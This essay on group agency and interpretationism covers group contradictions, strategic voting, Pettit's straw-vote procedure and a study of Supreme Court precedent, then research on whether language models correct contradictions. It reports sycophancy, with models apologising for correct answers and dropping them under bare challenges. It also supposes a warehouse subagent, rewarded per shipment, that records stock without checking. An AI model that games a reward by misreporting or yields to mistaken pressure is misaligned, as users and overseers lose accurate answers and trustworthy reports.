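According to interpretationism, a system is an agent with beliefs and goals if attributing them explains and predicts its behaviour well enough, whatever is going on inside it. A warehouse system whose decisions fit a four-row table therefore has beliefs, even if some contradict others. Some critics accept this test but argue that groups fail it, because we can predict them better by looking at their members. Others think that groups have intentions but that we ask less of them than of individuals.

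### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do, and Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, illustrates two of them with a computer keyboard. From the design stance, we assume a thing works as its designer intended, so we expect the L key to produce an L. From the physical stance, we predict from the thing's materials and the laws of nature, so if we know somebody has spilled water on the keyboard, we may expect the key to do nothing.

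We take the intentional stance toward a system when we work out which beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation and predict that it will act on them. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Working out its next move from its circuits would take far too long, but a decent player can often guess the move by assuming that the computer knows the rules and wants to win. Dennett thinks the method works with people almost all the time, and also with most other mammals and even some plants. In his view, believing something is just being a system for which the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour includes that belief.

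Deborah Tollefsen applies this to organisations, arguing that we miss "real patterns of social behavior" if we look only at what individuals believe and want. List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) compares studying a group's members to taking the physical stance towards a person. We can say that someone wants tea without knowing which neurons are firing, and the description stays useful even if different neurons do the same job tomorrow. Similarly, we may be able to say that a company wants to enter a new market without knowing who voted for it, and this may still be true after half the board has resigned.

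### When a contradiction ruins prediction

For an interpretationist, a contradiction makes a collective lose its agency only if it stops us from predicting what the collective does by attributing beliefs to it. Suppose two pages in a company's archive give different years for its founding, and nobody would ever act on either. We don't need either belief to predict what the company does, so we have no reason to attribute them to it, and the contradiction is only in the company's files.

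Few contradictions have as little effect on behaviour as this one, since answering a question is also a kind of behaviour. If the press office would tell a journalist that the company was founded in 1987 and the sales team would print 1989 in a brochure, the company has conflicting beliefs about its age. But the conflict makes almost no difference to how well we can predict what the company will do, so it still counts as an agent.

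At the other extreme, a contradiction might affect everything a system does. Suppose that, according to one entry in the warehouse store, all stock figures count single items, and according to another they count boxes of ten. Every decision that involves a quantity depends on which is right. If dispatch always relies on the first entry and the subagent that buys stock always relies on the second, we can still use the system's beliefs to predict and explain what it does, even though it runs the warehouse badly. When the figure for pumps falls to 40, the buyer will think there are 400 and order no more, so dispatch will eventually run out.

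Suppose instead that each subagent uses whichever entry its search happens to return first. Attributing beliefs about quantities no longer helps us predict whether the warehouse will buy more pumps. We would do better to read the search logs, which means switching to the design stance. If every action depended on quantities in this way, the system would have no beliefs left. The two warehouses have the same contradiction, and it affects the same decisions, but only the first handles it in a regular way. So we can't tell how much a contradiction damages agency just by counting the decisions it affects.

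Awkwardly for this test, predictability depends partly on who is predicting. A customer sees only emails and parcels, while an engineer with the full logs might predict every shipment without mentioning beliefs. Dennett accepts that something is an agent "only in relation to the strategies of someone" trying to predict it. But the engineer would have to consult the logs for each decision, and might have to start again if the company replaced its subagents with a different model. The prediction "it thinks the pump is in stock, so it will ship the order" would still hold after the replacement. Researchers can measure how well such predictions work for language models, so an interpretationist need not rely on intuition.

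### Members who vote to get their way

Moen's main objection to group agents is that a group's members, unlike a brain's neurons, have goals of their own, so they can misreport what they think to get the decision they want. *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021) describes a political party whose three members vote on whether to support cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions. They all accept that the party should support cuts if three conditions hold. The table shows what each member believes, with any vote that differs in brackets.

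| | Emissions cause global warming | Cuts won't harm the economy | Cuts won't intolerably limit liberty | The party should support cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes (votes no) | no | yes (votes no) | no |
| C | yes (votes no) | yes (votes no) | no | no |
| Party | no | no | no | no |

If everyone voted honestly, each condition would win a majority. The party draws its conclusions from these votes, so it would have to support cuts that two of its three members oppose. B and C could prevent this by defeating a single condition, but they don't know how the others will vote, so they reject all three. The party therefore denies that emissions cause warming, even though every member believes they do.

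Moen argues that we can't understand this judgment by treating the party as an agent. Dennett allows agents to have false beliefs if something explains the mistake, such as misleading evidence or the effort of finding out more. Here the evidence is plain and every member knows it. Only the members' goals explain the vote, so Moen thinks we should treat the party as a collection of agents. List and Pettit themselves describe a similar failure. If every member accepts a claim but expects the others to reject it and would rather conform, the group may reject it unanimously.

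But the party isn't very hard to predict. If we know that it wants to avoid cutting emissions, we can guess that it will deny the science. Moen discusses an individual, Linda, who denies the same evidence because she doesn't want to consume less. He argues that her denial differs from the party's because there are no smaller agents inside her with their own strategies. This is true, but interpretationists deliberately ignore what is inside a system. If Linda's motive makes her denial intelligible, the party's motive should make its denial intelligible too. Moen doesn't claim that the intentional stance never works for groups, only that it works less reliably than for individuals. To show this, we would need to know how often strategic votes produce judgments that we couldn't have predicted from the group's own goals, and we can't learn that from constructed examples.

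A group can also reach a conclusion that all its members reject even when nobody is being strategic. Moen takes an example from Dietrich and List in which different experts decide different claims. In the warehouse, the stock subagents might decide whether the pump is in stock, and the dispatch subagents whether order 12 ships today if the pump is in stock. The stock subagents report that the pump is in stock, but privately expect the order to be late anyway. The dispatch subagents report that the order ships today if the pump is in stock, but privately think the pump is missing. The system concludes that order 12 ships today, though no subagent believes it. This conclusion is easy to predict if we attribute the two reported claims to the system and expect it to draw the obvious inference, although Moen thinks such a judgment will look inexplicable at the level of the group. It would be much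 harder to predict by asking the subagents whether the order will ship.

### Who controls a group's judgments?

Strategic voting can also make a group consistent. List and Pettit say that a group has a kind of autonomy because two groups whose members hold the same opinions can reach different judgments by using different procedures. Moen replies that when members vote strategically, their priorities determine the outcome whatever the procedure.

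His example is a committee that will grant an academic tenure if and only if she is both a good researcher and a good teacher. Member A thinks she is both, B thinks she is only a good researcher, and C thinks she is only a good teacher. If they vote honestly on the two conditions and let the results decide the case, she gets tenure because each condition passes two to one, but if they vote honestly on tenure itself, she is turned down because only A votes for her.

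Suppose B and C care only about denying her tenure. When the committee votes on the conditions, B will vote against her research and C against her teaching, so the committee refuses her tenure under both procedures. Now suppose B cares most that the committee recognises her research, and C that it recognises her teaching. When the committee votes on tenure itself, both will vote for it, because a committee that refused tenure would have to deny at least one of her strengths. She gets tenure under both procedures.

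However, this argument depends on which condition each member cares about. Suppose that B cares most about the committee recording that the candidate's teaching is poor, and C cares most about it recording that her research is weak. When the committee votes on the conditions, each is outvoted on the one that matters to them, and she gets tenure unless B and C agree to trade votes. When it votes on tenure directly, neither has any reason to support her, and she doesn't get it. The procedure changes the outcome in this case, so Moen has shown only that members can sometimes determine the outcome whatever the procedure.

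List and Pettit suggest two remedies for strategic voting. A group can choose a procedure that suits its members' priorities, or it can encourage honest voting by making it a way for members to earn one another's approval. Moen thinks the first remedy leaves the members' priorities in control. The second works only if members know one another's real opinions, want approval, and approve of honest votes. They may not approve if most of them like the result of dishonest voting.

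The argument also depends on members having something to gain from misleading one another. If the designers of the warehouse system reward the dispatch subagent for every order it ships, it may learn to record pumps as in stock without checking. But if the subagents aim only at the shared task, they have no reason to mislead one another, and in this respect they are more like neurons than committee members. Moen's objection would then give us no reason to deny that the system is an agent.

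### Useful fictions

*Groups as fictional agents* (Moen 2023) starts from the principle of parsimony that we should attribute no more of a mind to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. If the members' beliefs and goals explain what a group does, we don't need to attribute any to the group itself. Whoever sets the agenda may also have more influence than the group's procedure does. In the tenure case, if B decides what the committee votes on, B can secure either result by choosing between a vote on the conditions and a vote on tenure.

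Moen doesn't want people to stop talking about what companies believe or want. He accepts three ways in which group agency can be a useful fiction:

- It can be a figure of speech that saves time, as when we say that a company "wants" something.
- It can be a way of giving weight to the decisions of the people who speak for a group. (Thomas Hobbes thought that a group could act only through such people.)
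- It can be a simplified model, as when scholars of international relations treat a country as wanting to cut its defence budget if its neighbour does the same.

On this view, contradictions can't take away a group's agency, because the group never had any, but they can make the fiction less useful. A fictionalist who models a warehouse as an agent still needs to know how much inconsistency the model can contain and still be useful, and would find out by checking its predictions, as an interpretationist would.

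Pettit (2014) distinguishes the three kinds of fiction in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* in order to reject them all. Hobbes assumed that a group could speak through its majority, but Pettit points out that majorities can contradict themselves, so a group may have to work out a position that differs from its members' votes. As for simplified models, Pettit argues that if we can successfully interpret a group as an agent, its agency is not fictional. List is more cautious and treats successful interpretation only as a good sign that a group is an agent.

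In a footnote to *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) responds briefly to Moen. He agrees that members "remain ultimately in charge" and says that group agency takes no power away from them. Moen and Pettit therefore disagree about whether this control makes the group's own agency redundant.

Pettit's account of flexibility gives a reason to think that it doesn't. Suppose strangers on a beach form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but we can't infer from anything about the group what it would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company, by contrast, has goals and procedures for handling new situations, and these can outlast its staff. They may therefore be a better guide to how the company will respond to a new competitor next year than the preferences of employees who might have left by then.

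Moen's explanations of votes are weaker on this point. Moen can say that B cared most about the conditions if B votes honestly and the committee gives the academic tenure, or most about the result if B votes dishonestly and the committee refuses it. We can explain any vote if we choose the preferences afterwards, just as we could explain a coin-tosser by adding a fragment for every minute. To predict the next vote, we need to know the members' preferences in advance, and outsiders often know much more about an organisation's stated goals than about its members' preferences.

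### Do groups need to be less rational?

In *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, Flanagan (2017) accepts that groups have intentions but concludes that group agency, unlike individual agency, is non-rational. Flanagan starts from the impossibility theorem, which implies that a group's attitudes can't always be both rational and fixed by a rule that takes its members' attitudes as input. List and Pettit respond by giving up the rule, but Flanagan keeps it and gives up rationality instead.

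Flanagan reasons that a person can tell us what they believe, so we don't need to know which brain processes produced the belief. A group can't speak for itself, and its spokesperson has to learn its opinion from somewhere. He concludes that we can identify a group's intention only if we know its members' attitudes and the rule that combines them. Any such rule will sometimes produce an intention that conflicts with the group's own beliefs.

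Flanagan concludes that group agency is "not wholly rational", which is a weaker claim than "non-rational". He still requires a group's preferences to be free of cycles. Suppose three people rank three options as x, y, z; as y, z, x; and as z, x, y. Majorities then prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, and Flanagan thinks we would hesitate to say that the group intends any of them. But he doesn't require a group's intentions to fit its beliefs about the reasons for them. So on his view the three owners' company intends not to buy the safety guard, though it accepts every reason for buying it.

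Pettit holds that an authorised spokesperson's words make something the group's attitude, so he would deny that the spokesperson has to discover what the group thinks. We could then learn what a group thinks without knowing how anyone voted. An interpretationist would add that we can often tell from what the group does. For example, a customer who receives a pump can infer that the warehouse thought it had one. Flanagan doubts that behaviour other than speech could reveal something as specific as a decision to ban a drug, but an official seizing shipments of the drug is fairly good evidence of such a decision.

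Flanagan also compares groups with individuals held to a very demanding standard. A smoker may accept every reason for quitting and still intend to have another cigarette. If we attribute that intention to the smoker despite the conflict, we are being as tolerant as Flanagan thinks we should be of the company.

### How judges treat a divided court

The study *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* looks for evidence in how judges use past decisions of the US Supreme Court. The justices publish their reasons, so we can see when a majority agrees on a result but not on why. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), five of the nine justices upheld a law that let residents of Washington, D.C. sue citizens of the states in federal court. Three gave one reason and two gave another, and a majority of the Court rejected each. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who dissented, complained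 that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result".

The winner of such a case is clear, but later courts have disagreed about what else the case settled. Some have followed the justices' votes on the separate issues, and others have followed the outcome.

The study focuses on cases where a majority of the Court agreed on an intermediate reason for the result but disagreed about the premise behind it. It argues that later judges should give the shared reason and the premises behind it equal authority if they treat the Court as one rational agent, but should give the shared reason more authority if they only count votes.

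The researchers read 146 divided decisions from an existing catalogue covering 1946 to 2010 and found five suitable cases. They also searched public databases with OpenAI's o3 model, which proposed 24 cases, and 15 of these passed a manual check. The two searches produced 16 different cases, but two were too recent for the citation database, which left 14. OpenAI's GPT-5 then classified each later citation as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers ignored the neutral citations and scored each reason or premise by how far its positive citations outnumbered its negative ones.

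In each case, they compared the shared reason with two premises. One came from the plurality, the justices who announced the Court's decision, and the other came from the concurrence, the justices who agreed with the result for a different reason.

| Shared reason compared with | Scored higher | Scored lower | Tied | Median difference | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plurality's premise | 9 cases | 3 | 2 | 0.034 | about 0.04 |
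| The concurrence's premise | 11 cases | 2 | 1 | 0.030 | about 0.01 |

Judges therefore tended to treat the shared reason as the stronger precedent, but only slightly. It scored higher than both premises in 7 of the 14 cases. A joint test of whether it tends to outscore both gave a p-value of 0.073, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and counting ties against the hypothesis raised the p-value to 0.212.

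The study concludes that judges trace the Court's views to a majority of its members, and tentatively suggests that we expect a different rationality from majoritarian bodies than from individuals. The evidence for this is thin, because the study didn't look at any individuals. If a single judge gave a firm ruling on doubtful grounds, later judges might well rely on the ruling more than on the grounds. Lawyers also have good reason to count votes whatever they think about group minds, since an argument that five justices accepted is more likely to win the next case than one that three accepted.

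### The same threshold, a lower one or none

Moen denies that the tenure committee is an agent even though it is perfectly consistent after B and C have voted strategically, so the dispute with him is not about how much inconsistency a group can have and still be an agent. List and Pettit do disagree with Flanagan about that, since he holds groups to a lower standard of consistency than individuals and they hold both to the same standard.

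Whether Flanagan's standard is lower depends on what we require of individuals. If individuals need only the minimal rationality that Cherniak described, neither the theorem nor the study of precedent shows that groups need less.

Some contradictions would baffle us in a person but not in a group, so groups may seem able to carry more inconsistency. If one person accepted every reason for buying a guard, had no other reason against it, and calmly refused to buy it, we would wonder whether we had misunderstood them. The three owners' company doesn't puzzle us once we learn that its owners vote directly on the purchase. But we are then taking the design stance, predicting what the company will do from its voting rule, and its beliefs about the guard no longer help. For an interpretationist, this is a reason to doubt that the company has those beliefs, just as it would be for a person.

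## Agency as the capacity to notice and correct contradictions

Suppose somebody shows the three owners that their company accepts every reason for buying the safety guard but has still refused to buy it. They might ignore the inconsistency, or they might acknowledge it and vote again. In *Rationality, Reasoning and Group Agency* (2007), Pettit argues that this difference bears on whether the company is an agent. A creature able to reason can count as an agent despite behaving irrationally, as long as it recognises the standard it is breaking and tends to correct itself.

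### Recognising a standard

Pettit's robot that sets cylinders upright can't react in either of these ways. It has beliefs about cylinders but none about its own beliefs, so it never notices when two of its beliefs conflict. If it registers a cylinder as both upright and fallen, its wiring may happen to remove one of these beliefs, but the robot can't set out to remove it. To count as an agent, it only has to behave rationally, at least most of the time and in the conditions its designers had in mind.

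People also have beliefs about claims, for example that two claims can't both be true or that one follows from another. Pettit uses "reasoning" to mean deliberately asking about such things to keep one's attitudes in order. A dog that hears its owner's car may come to expect dinner without any reasoning. A person can ask whether the car shows that dinner is coming, and give up a belief because of the answer.

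A woman who has accepted two dinner invitations for the same evening has two intentions she can't both carry out. When a friend points this out, she is embarrassed and rings one of her hosts to apologise. Nobody concludes that she had no intentions for the evening, because she treats both promises as her own and the clash as her mistake.

Cherniak also expected agents to eliminate some of their contradictions, but he didn't require them to regard contradictions as faults. Pettit requires more self-awareness but tolerates more inconsistent behaviour. An interpretationist can accept much of this, because if people usually correct a contradiction once someone points it out, we can predict the correction even if we couldn't have predicted the contradiction.

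Pettit thinks that groups depend on this capacity more than individuals do. A person's brain keeps most of their beliefs in order without deliberate effort, but a group has no brain of its own, and the impossibility theorem rules out a large class of voting rules that might have done this automatically for a group. Members who vote on each question as they see it may never learn that the group has contradicted itself. They need feedback on what the group has already committed itself to and what follows from it, so that they can adjust.

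### Letting earlier judgments settle later ones

The simplest way to use such feedback is a sequential priority rule. The group takes questions one at a time. If its earlier judgments imply an answer to the next question, it adopts that answer regardless of what the members think. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote.

The rule guarantees consistency, as long as someone can work out what the earlier judgments imply. But the results depend on the order of the questions. The three voters from the discursive dilemma accept each of p, q and r by two votes to one and unanimously reject "p and q and r". If they vote on p, q and r first, the group accepts all three and then has to accept the conjunction, although every member thinks it is false. If they reject the conjunction first and then accept p and q, the group has to reject r, although two members accept it.

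| Question that comes last | p | q | r | p and q and r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and q and r | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| r | yes | yes | no | no |
| q | yes | no | yes | no |
| p | no | yes | yes | no |

In this example, any three of the majority judgments determine the answer to the fourth question, so the result depends only on which question comes last. The four questions can come in 24 orders, six for each row of the table. The members' opinions and evidence are the same in all 24 orders.

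Pettit objects that a group following this rule responds badly to evidence, and responding well to evidence is one of his three standards for agents. When a person sees that their beliefs imply something absurd, they often reject one of those beliefs, but the priority rule never lets a group do this. In the warehouse, the rule would make the store keep entry 1, from the delivery note, and reject the later report of an empty shelf. The store would be consistent, but dispatch would keep looking for a pump that wasn't there.

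### Voting, checking and voting again

Pettit's alternative is the straw-vote procedure, in which the first vote on each question is provisional and the group can revise any of its judgments, old or new.

1. The members vote on each question as it comes up and check whether the result is consistent with the group's earlier judgments.
2. If it isn't, they identify the judgments that together produce the contradiction.
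3. They consider those judgments as a group and decide which one it would be best to reverse.
4. They vote again on that claim.
5. If the new vote reverses the old judgment, the group adopts the new one. If it doesn't, the members go back to step 3.
6. If they see no prospect of success, they try to quarantine the contradiction, leaving it in place but keeping it from affecting other decisions.
7. If they can't quarantine it, perhaps because it concerns something central to the group's aims, they have to admit defeat on those questions and may even have to disband.

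Suppose the three voters reach step 3 with their four judgments. Of the three simple claims, A rejects only q, B only p, and C only r, so each would probably like the group to reverse a different judgment. If they vote on q again and nobody has changed their mind, B and C will still accept it. The same will happen with p and r, so the group will keep reaching the same judgments.

At least one member therefore has to vote differently. Reversing the group's judgment on q takes one more vote against it, from B or C, while accepting the conjunction would take votes from two members who currently reject it. The discussion may change someone's mind. Or B may still think q is true but vote against it so that the group has a position it can act on. In that case B is voting on what the group should hold rather than on what B believes.

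The procedure escapes the impossibility theorem because members' opinions before the meeting don't determine the result. It doesn't guarantee agreement, which is why Pettit needs the last two steps. Members can also exploit it strategically. In Moen's tenure committee, a member who wanted to block the candidate could steer the discussion at step 3 towards whichever judgment was easiest to overturn. Step 1 is also a lot of work for a group with thousands of judgments on record, whoever does it.

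To quarantine a contradiction, someone has to know about it and work out which decisions must not rely on it. This distinguishes quarantine from the fragmentation of the council whose highways and parking departments disagreed about Mill Lane. Nobody there had decided to keep the records apart, and the arrangement failed as soon as a decision needed both. The warehouse could mark its pump entries as disputed and stop every subagent from shipping, buying or promising pumps until somebody had checked the shelf, while still booking the forklift as usual. The quarantine would also have to cover whatever the subagents had already inferred from the disputed entries. If one had written "order 12 ships today" in the store, and only entries 1 and 2 were marked, subagents could still act on that inference.

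### The journal's three promises

Pettit imagines an academic journal whose editorial committee decides everything by majority vote. In January the committee promises subscribers that the price won't go up for five years. At midyear it decides to send submissions to external reviewers and be bound by their verdicts. In December it has to decide whether to treat technical papers, which are expensive to produce, on equal terms with other papers.

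The committee's earlier decisions to freeze the price and use external review are reasons not to adopt equal treatment. The reviewers might approve a large number of technical papers, which the committee would then have to pay for without raising the price. Still, a majority may vote for equal treatment. Suppose that A supports the price freeze and equal treatment, B supports external review and equal treatment, and C supports the price freeze and external review. Each policy then gets two votes out of three, so the committee adopts a combination that the journal can't afford, even though it could afford the plan that any one member supports.

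The committee is more than three people with different plans because it made commitments, and subscribers are relying on one of them. An opinion poll makes no commitments in the name of the people polled, so if most want lower taxes and most want better hospitals, nobody expects them to meet and resolve any conflict between the two. The committee, however, can't excuse itself in December by pointing out that a different majority made the January promise. If its members accept this criticism and try to put things right, they are holding the committee to the standards of an agent. Pettit therefore regards it as a failing agent rather than a mere collection of people.

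Moen might reply that the three members recognise the mistake, not the committee. But none of the members is individually inconsistent. A, for example, never supported external review. The mistake exists only in the committee's record of decisions, and the members can correct it only by changing that record. This seems a good reason to credit the committee with noticing the mistake, at least when its members have the authority to change its commitments, which an outside accountant who spotted the same problem would lack.

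### An apology may change nothing

Now suppose the committee discusses its three policies every December, records its regret in the minutes and leaves all three in place. It recognises the standard but never corrects itself, so it meets only half of Pettit's criterion. We might still expect it to act after one bad year, but after twenty, subscribers can't use the minutes to predict what the journal will do. Pettit's word "tends" is no more precise than Cherniak's "some", so the criterion doesn't settle how many years of inaction are too many. But it does require acknowledgement to eventually affect behaviour.

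Language models are a useful test case because they apologise easily. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly stated that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, and a user replied that this didn't seem right. The model apologised for a mistake it hadn't made and repeated its correct answer: "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error."

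A model has to notice a real contradiction before it can correct it, and contradictions occur even in simple tasks. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) found that even leading models often gave inconsistent answers about simple relations, such as which of two events came first. One cause was a bias towards answering "before" rather than "after". Another was that a model asked how A relates to B sometimes gave B's relation to A instead. Even when someone points out a contradiction to a model, other difficulties remain.

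Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots about knowledge in English and Japanese. In one story, someone who has never skied learns about skiing from textbooks and videos. In earlier research with ordinary people, 68 per cent of Japanese speakers said this person knows how to ski, compared with 19 per cent of English speakers. The chatbots also gave conflicting answers in the two languages. When shown the conflict, most said they had been inconsistent, but their corrected answers were often inconsistent again. The original answers may not have been inconsistent, because Mizumoto and colleagues think the English and Japanese expressions for "knows how" stand for different concepts, in which case both answers could have been right.

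The mistakes are clearer when new evidence rules out an earlier answer. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested models on questions about videos, revealing clues one at a time, and examined cases where a model's last answer fitted all the clues so far but the next clue contradicted it. In these cases, fourteen models with publicly available weights repeated the refuted answer 29 to 65 per cent of the time. Four leading commercial models repeated it only 14.7 to 29.4 per cent of the time, but they moved to an answer that fitted every clue in just 38.9 to 61.7 per cent of cases. So they often gave up the refuted answer without finding a good replacement, which removes one contradiction but may create another.

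A model can also change its answer superficially while still relying on the old assumption. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) use the example of an assistant that takes "tomorrow's review" to mean a board meeting. When the user explains that it is a review of a failed product launch, the assistant adds a list of causes, but its memo still reads as if it were meant to impress a board. To measure this effect, the researchers gave two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models ambiguous requests and then clarified them.

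| Task | Acknowledged the correction | Revised the work | Traces of the old assumption (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% | 0.149 |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% | 0.164 |
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% | 0.213 |

In coding, the models acknowledged corrections more often than they acted on them, perhaps because an early assumption affects so many parts of a program. In writing, they acted on corrections more often than they acknowledged them. One of the two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged the results, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

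The order of information mattered here too, as it does under the priority rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at 50 per cent of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8 per cent when the ambiguous request came first, although the information was equivalent. In a smaller test, telling the models to discard their earlier assumptions and start again raised success from 17.5 to 27.5 per cent and removed every measured trace of the old assumption. Keeping an explicit record of the current state of the task did not help, and the score for old traces was higher with such a record (0.295) than with the plain conversation (0.177). This suggests that a shared store may not keep a system's commitments up to date by itself.

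A model can also correct an answer without recognising what was wrong with it. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) looked at cases where models had corrected stereotyped answers about gender, age or nationality. The models could also identify the stereotype in no more than 67 per cent of these cases. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the written reasoning in 71 pairs of opposite answers that a model had given to the same question under different conditions. The average similarity was 0.784, only slightly below the 0.817 for pairs with the same answer and far above the 0.140 for unrelated pieces of reasoning. If the reasoning had explained the change of answer, it should have changed more. Cherniak could count such corrections towards minimal rationality, but they are weak evidence that a model recognises the standard it has broken.

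### Corrections that don't last

A committee that reversed its policy in December and restored the old one in January would not have corrected much. Commercial chatbots can lose a correction in the same way whenever a user opens a new conversation. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, studied harmful messages rather than contradictions, but their test of whether corrections last applies to any fault. They criticised the chatbots' faulty replies, and the chatbots acknowledged the fault. When the researchers sent the same requests in new conversations, on the same day and a week later, 96 to 100 per cent of the faults returned.

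This result isn't surprising, because the companies that run these systems don't retrain them after each complaint, and the new conversations contained no record of the old ones. Within a single conversation, a chatbot may notice a fault and correct it, and so have some claim to meet Pettit's criterion. The service as a whole has a weaker claim, because it doesn't carry those corrections into later conversations.

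Corrections last more reliably within one task, but agents still undo some of them. *SecondChance* (2026) tested AI agents that use software tools and had to recover from an error with the help of a plan. In one set of tasks, agents corrected the error in 84 runs and later undid the correction in 13 of them. In two other sets, the figures were 4 of 58 and 1 of 26. The paper also tested a version in which the test software made the correction and handed the task back to the agent. Agents undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 such runs, and 17 runs ended with it undone.

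Agents that keep notes between conversations can carry forward both corrections and mistakes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) reports that instructing an agent to edit its stored notes worked better than taking back a false claim in conversation. Two rounds of editing reduced later failures from 35.3 to 29.9 per cent in one agent and from 36.5 to 30.9 per cent in another, even though about three quarters of the false claims stayed in the notes. For the warehouse, this suggests that a subagent that realises the pump is missing should change the store as well as tell the subagent that asked.

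Pettit argues that groups need feedback on their commitments, but *StateWise* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that good feedback would solve most of the problem. It trained two small models to keep track of instructions that change during a conversation, such as a ban on commas that the user later lifts. The models learned to record which rules were in force almost perfectly, but they still followed rules that they had recorded as withdrawn. Every version of this training roughly doubled such relapses in one model, and none reduced them in the other. A further stage of training removed most of the relapses without changing how well the model kept its record. The model already had accurate feedback, but it had to learn separately to act on it. A company has the same problem if its staff can recite a new policy but still follow the old one.

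### Giving way to mistaken criticism

Pettit's criterion has another weakness if we test it only by pointing out real mistakes. A committee that reversed a policy whenever anybody complained would correct every genuine contradiction, but it would also abandon good policies, because it would be responding to complaints rather than to any standard of consistency.

Some language models come close to this. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told chemistry models that their answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The models gave up between 22 and 32 per cent of their correct answers and corrected only about 6 per cent of their wrong ones. The second figure counts only successful corrections, so the models may also have changed many wrong answers to other wrong answers. The researchers conclude that the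 models treated the feedback as an instruction to change the answer, not as evidence about it.

Other models overreact to criticism that is partly justified. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) describes a selection in which candidate B wins because of a priority rule. If someone then withdraws the priority, the highest score decides, and B may still win with 95 points against A's 80. Models often dropped B anyway, although the remaining evidence still supported B. In the straw-vote procedure, the same mistake would be to decide that the journal has no reason to freeze its price because one of several arguments for the freeze has failed.

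The same system can be both stubborn and too deferential. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and Google's Gemma 3 became more confident in an answer because they had already chosen it, but also gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted it. So a model that keeps its answer in one test may still give in to bad criticism in another.

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measures good and bad changes together and reports a more encouraging result. Four small models answered multiple-choice questions and received the same challenge after each answer: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The challenge gave no reason, so a model could benefit only by checking its own work. Lee varied how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model could write before giving its final answer. The table shows the results for two of the models on a broad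 set of exam questions.

| Model and limit on its reply | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |

When they had room to reason, both models corrected wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they abandoned right ones, so whether they changed an answer depended partly on whether it was correct. Earlier tests that allowed only a brief reply may have made models look more submissive than they are.

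The overall effect of a challenge also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is the share of right answers, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it drops, accuracy changes by (1 − a)c − ak. Out of 1,000 questions, Qwen3-4B first got 660 right. When challenged, it corrected about 147 of the 340 wrong answers and dropped about 90 of the right ones, a net gain of 57. The challenge helps only if a is below c/(c + k), which is about 76 per cent for this model. A model that was right 90 per cent of the time and reacted at the same rates would become less accurate, because it would have more right answers to drop. A group therefore has to be more selective about reopening its judgments as they become more accurate.

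The models' wording was a poor guide to whether they abandoned their answers. The OLMo-2 7B model opened 80 per cent of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but dropped only about 20 per cent of its correct answers, so counting concessions would have overstated its compliance.

Making a model less compliant can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. Lee adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activity while it answered without reasoning. One adjustment stopped it from ever abandoning a right answer, but also cut its rate of correcting wrong ones from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) similarly argues that suppressing a model's tendency to abandon right answers under pressure alone can damage its ability to correct wrong answers after seeing relevant evidence.

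A fair test of Pettit's criterion therefore needs false alarms as well as real contradictions. A subscriber could write to the journal committee complaining that the committee can't afford its three policies, and write again complaining that the price freeze conflicts with the colour of the cover. If the committee reopens its policies after the first letter and ignores the second, its members are probably responding to the contradiction. If it apologises for both and changes nothing, or changes something after each, the apologies are not evidence that it recognises a standard.

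## How consistent single language models are

A team of language-model agents might contradict itself because its members disagree or because each member contradicts itself. To tell which, we need to know how consistent one model is before anyone points out its mistakes. Measurements of this seem to conflict. In some tests, the strongest models answer as though everything they say about a case came from a single degree of belief. In others, models give probabilities that don't add up and bet against their own estimates. It is also unclear whether a language model ought to be consistent.

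### Which models ought to be consistent

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of a standard that applies to them, whereas a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it. Hofweber and colleagues hold that the standard applies to some language models but not to others.

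Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that beliefs are supposed to be true. A false belief is therefore defective just because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict how text continues. Its internal states do their job if they help it predict text, and a simple but false picture of the world might do that better than a true one. They conclude that a model with only this training generally has no beliefs, even if some of its states represent the world. They also see no reason why it should be consistent, since the text it learns from is full of contradictions.

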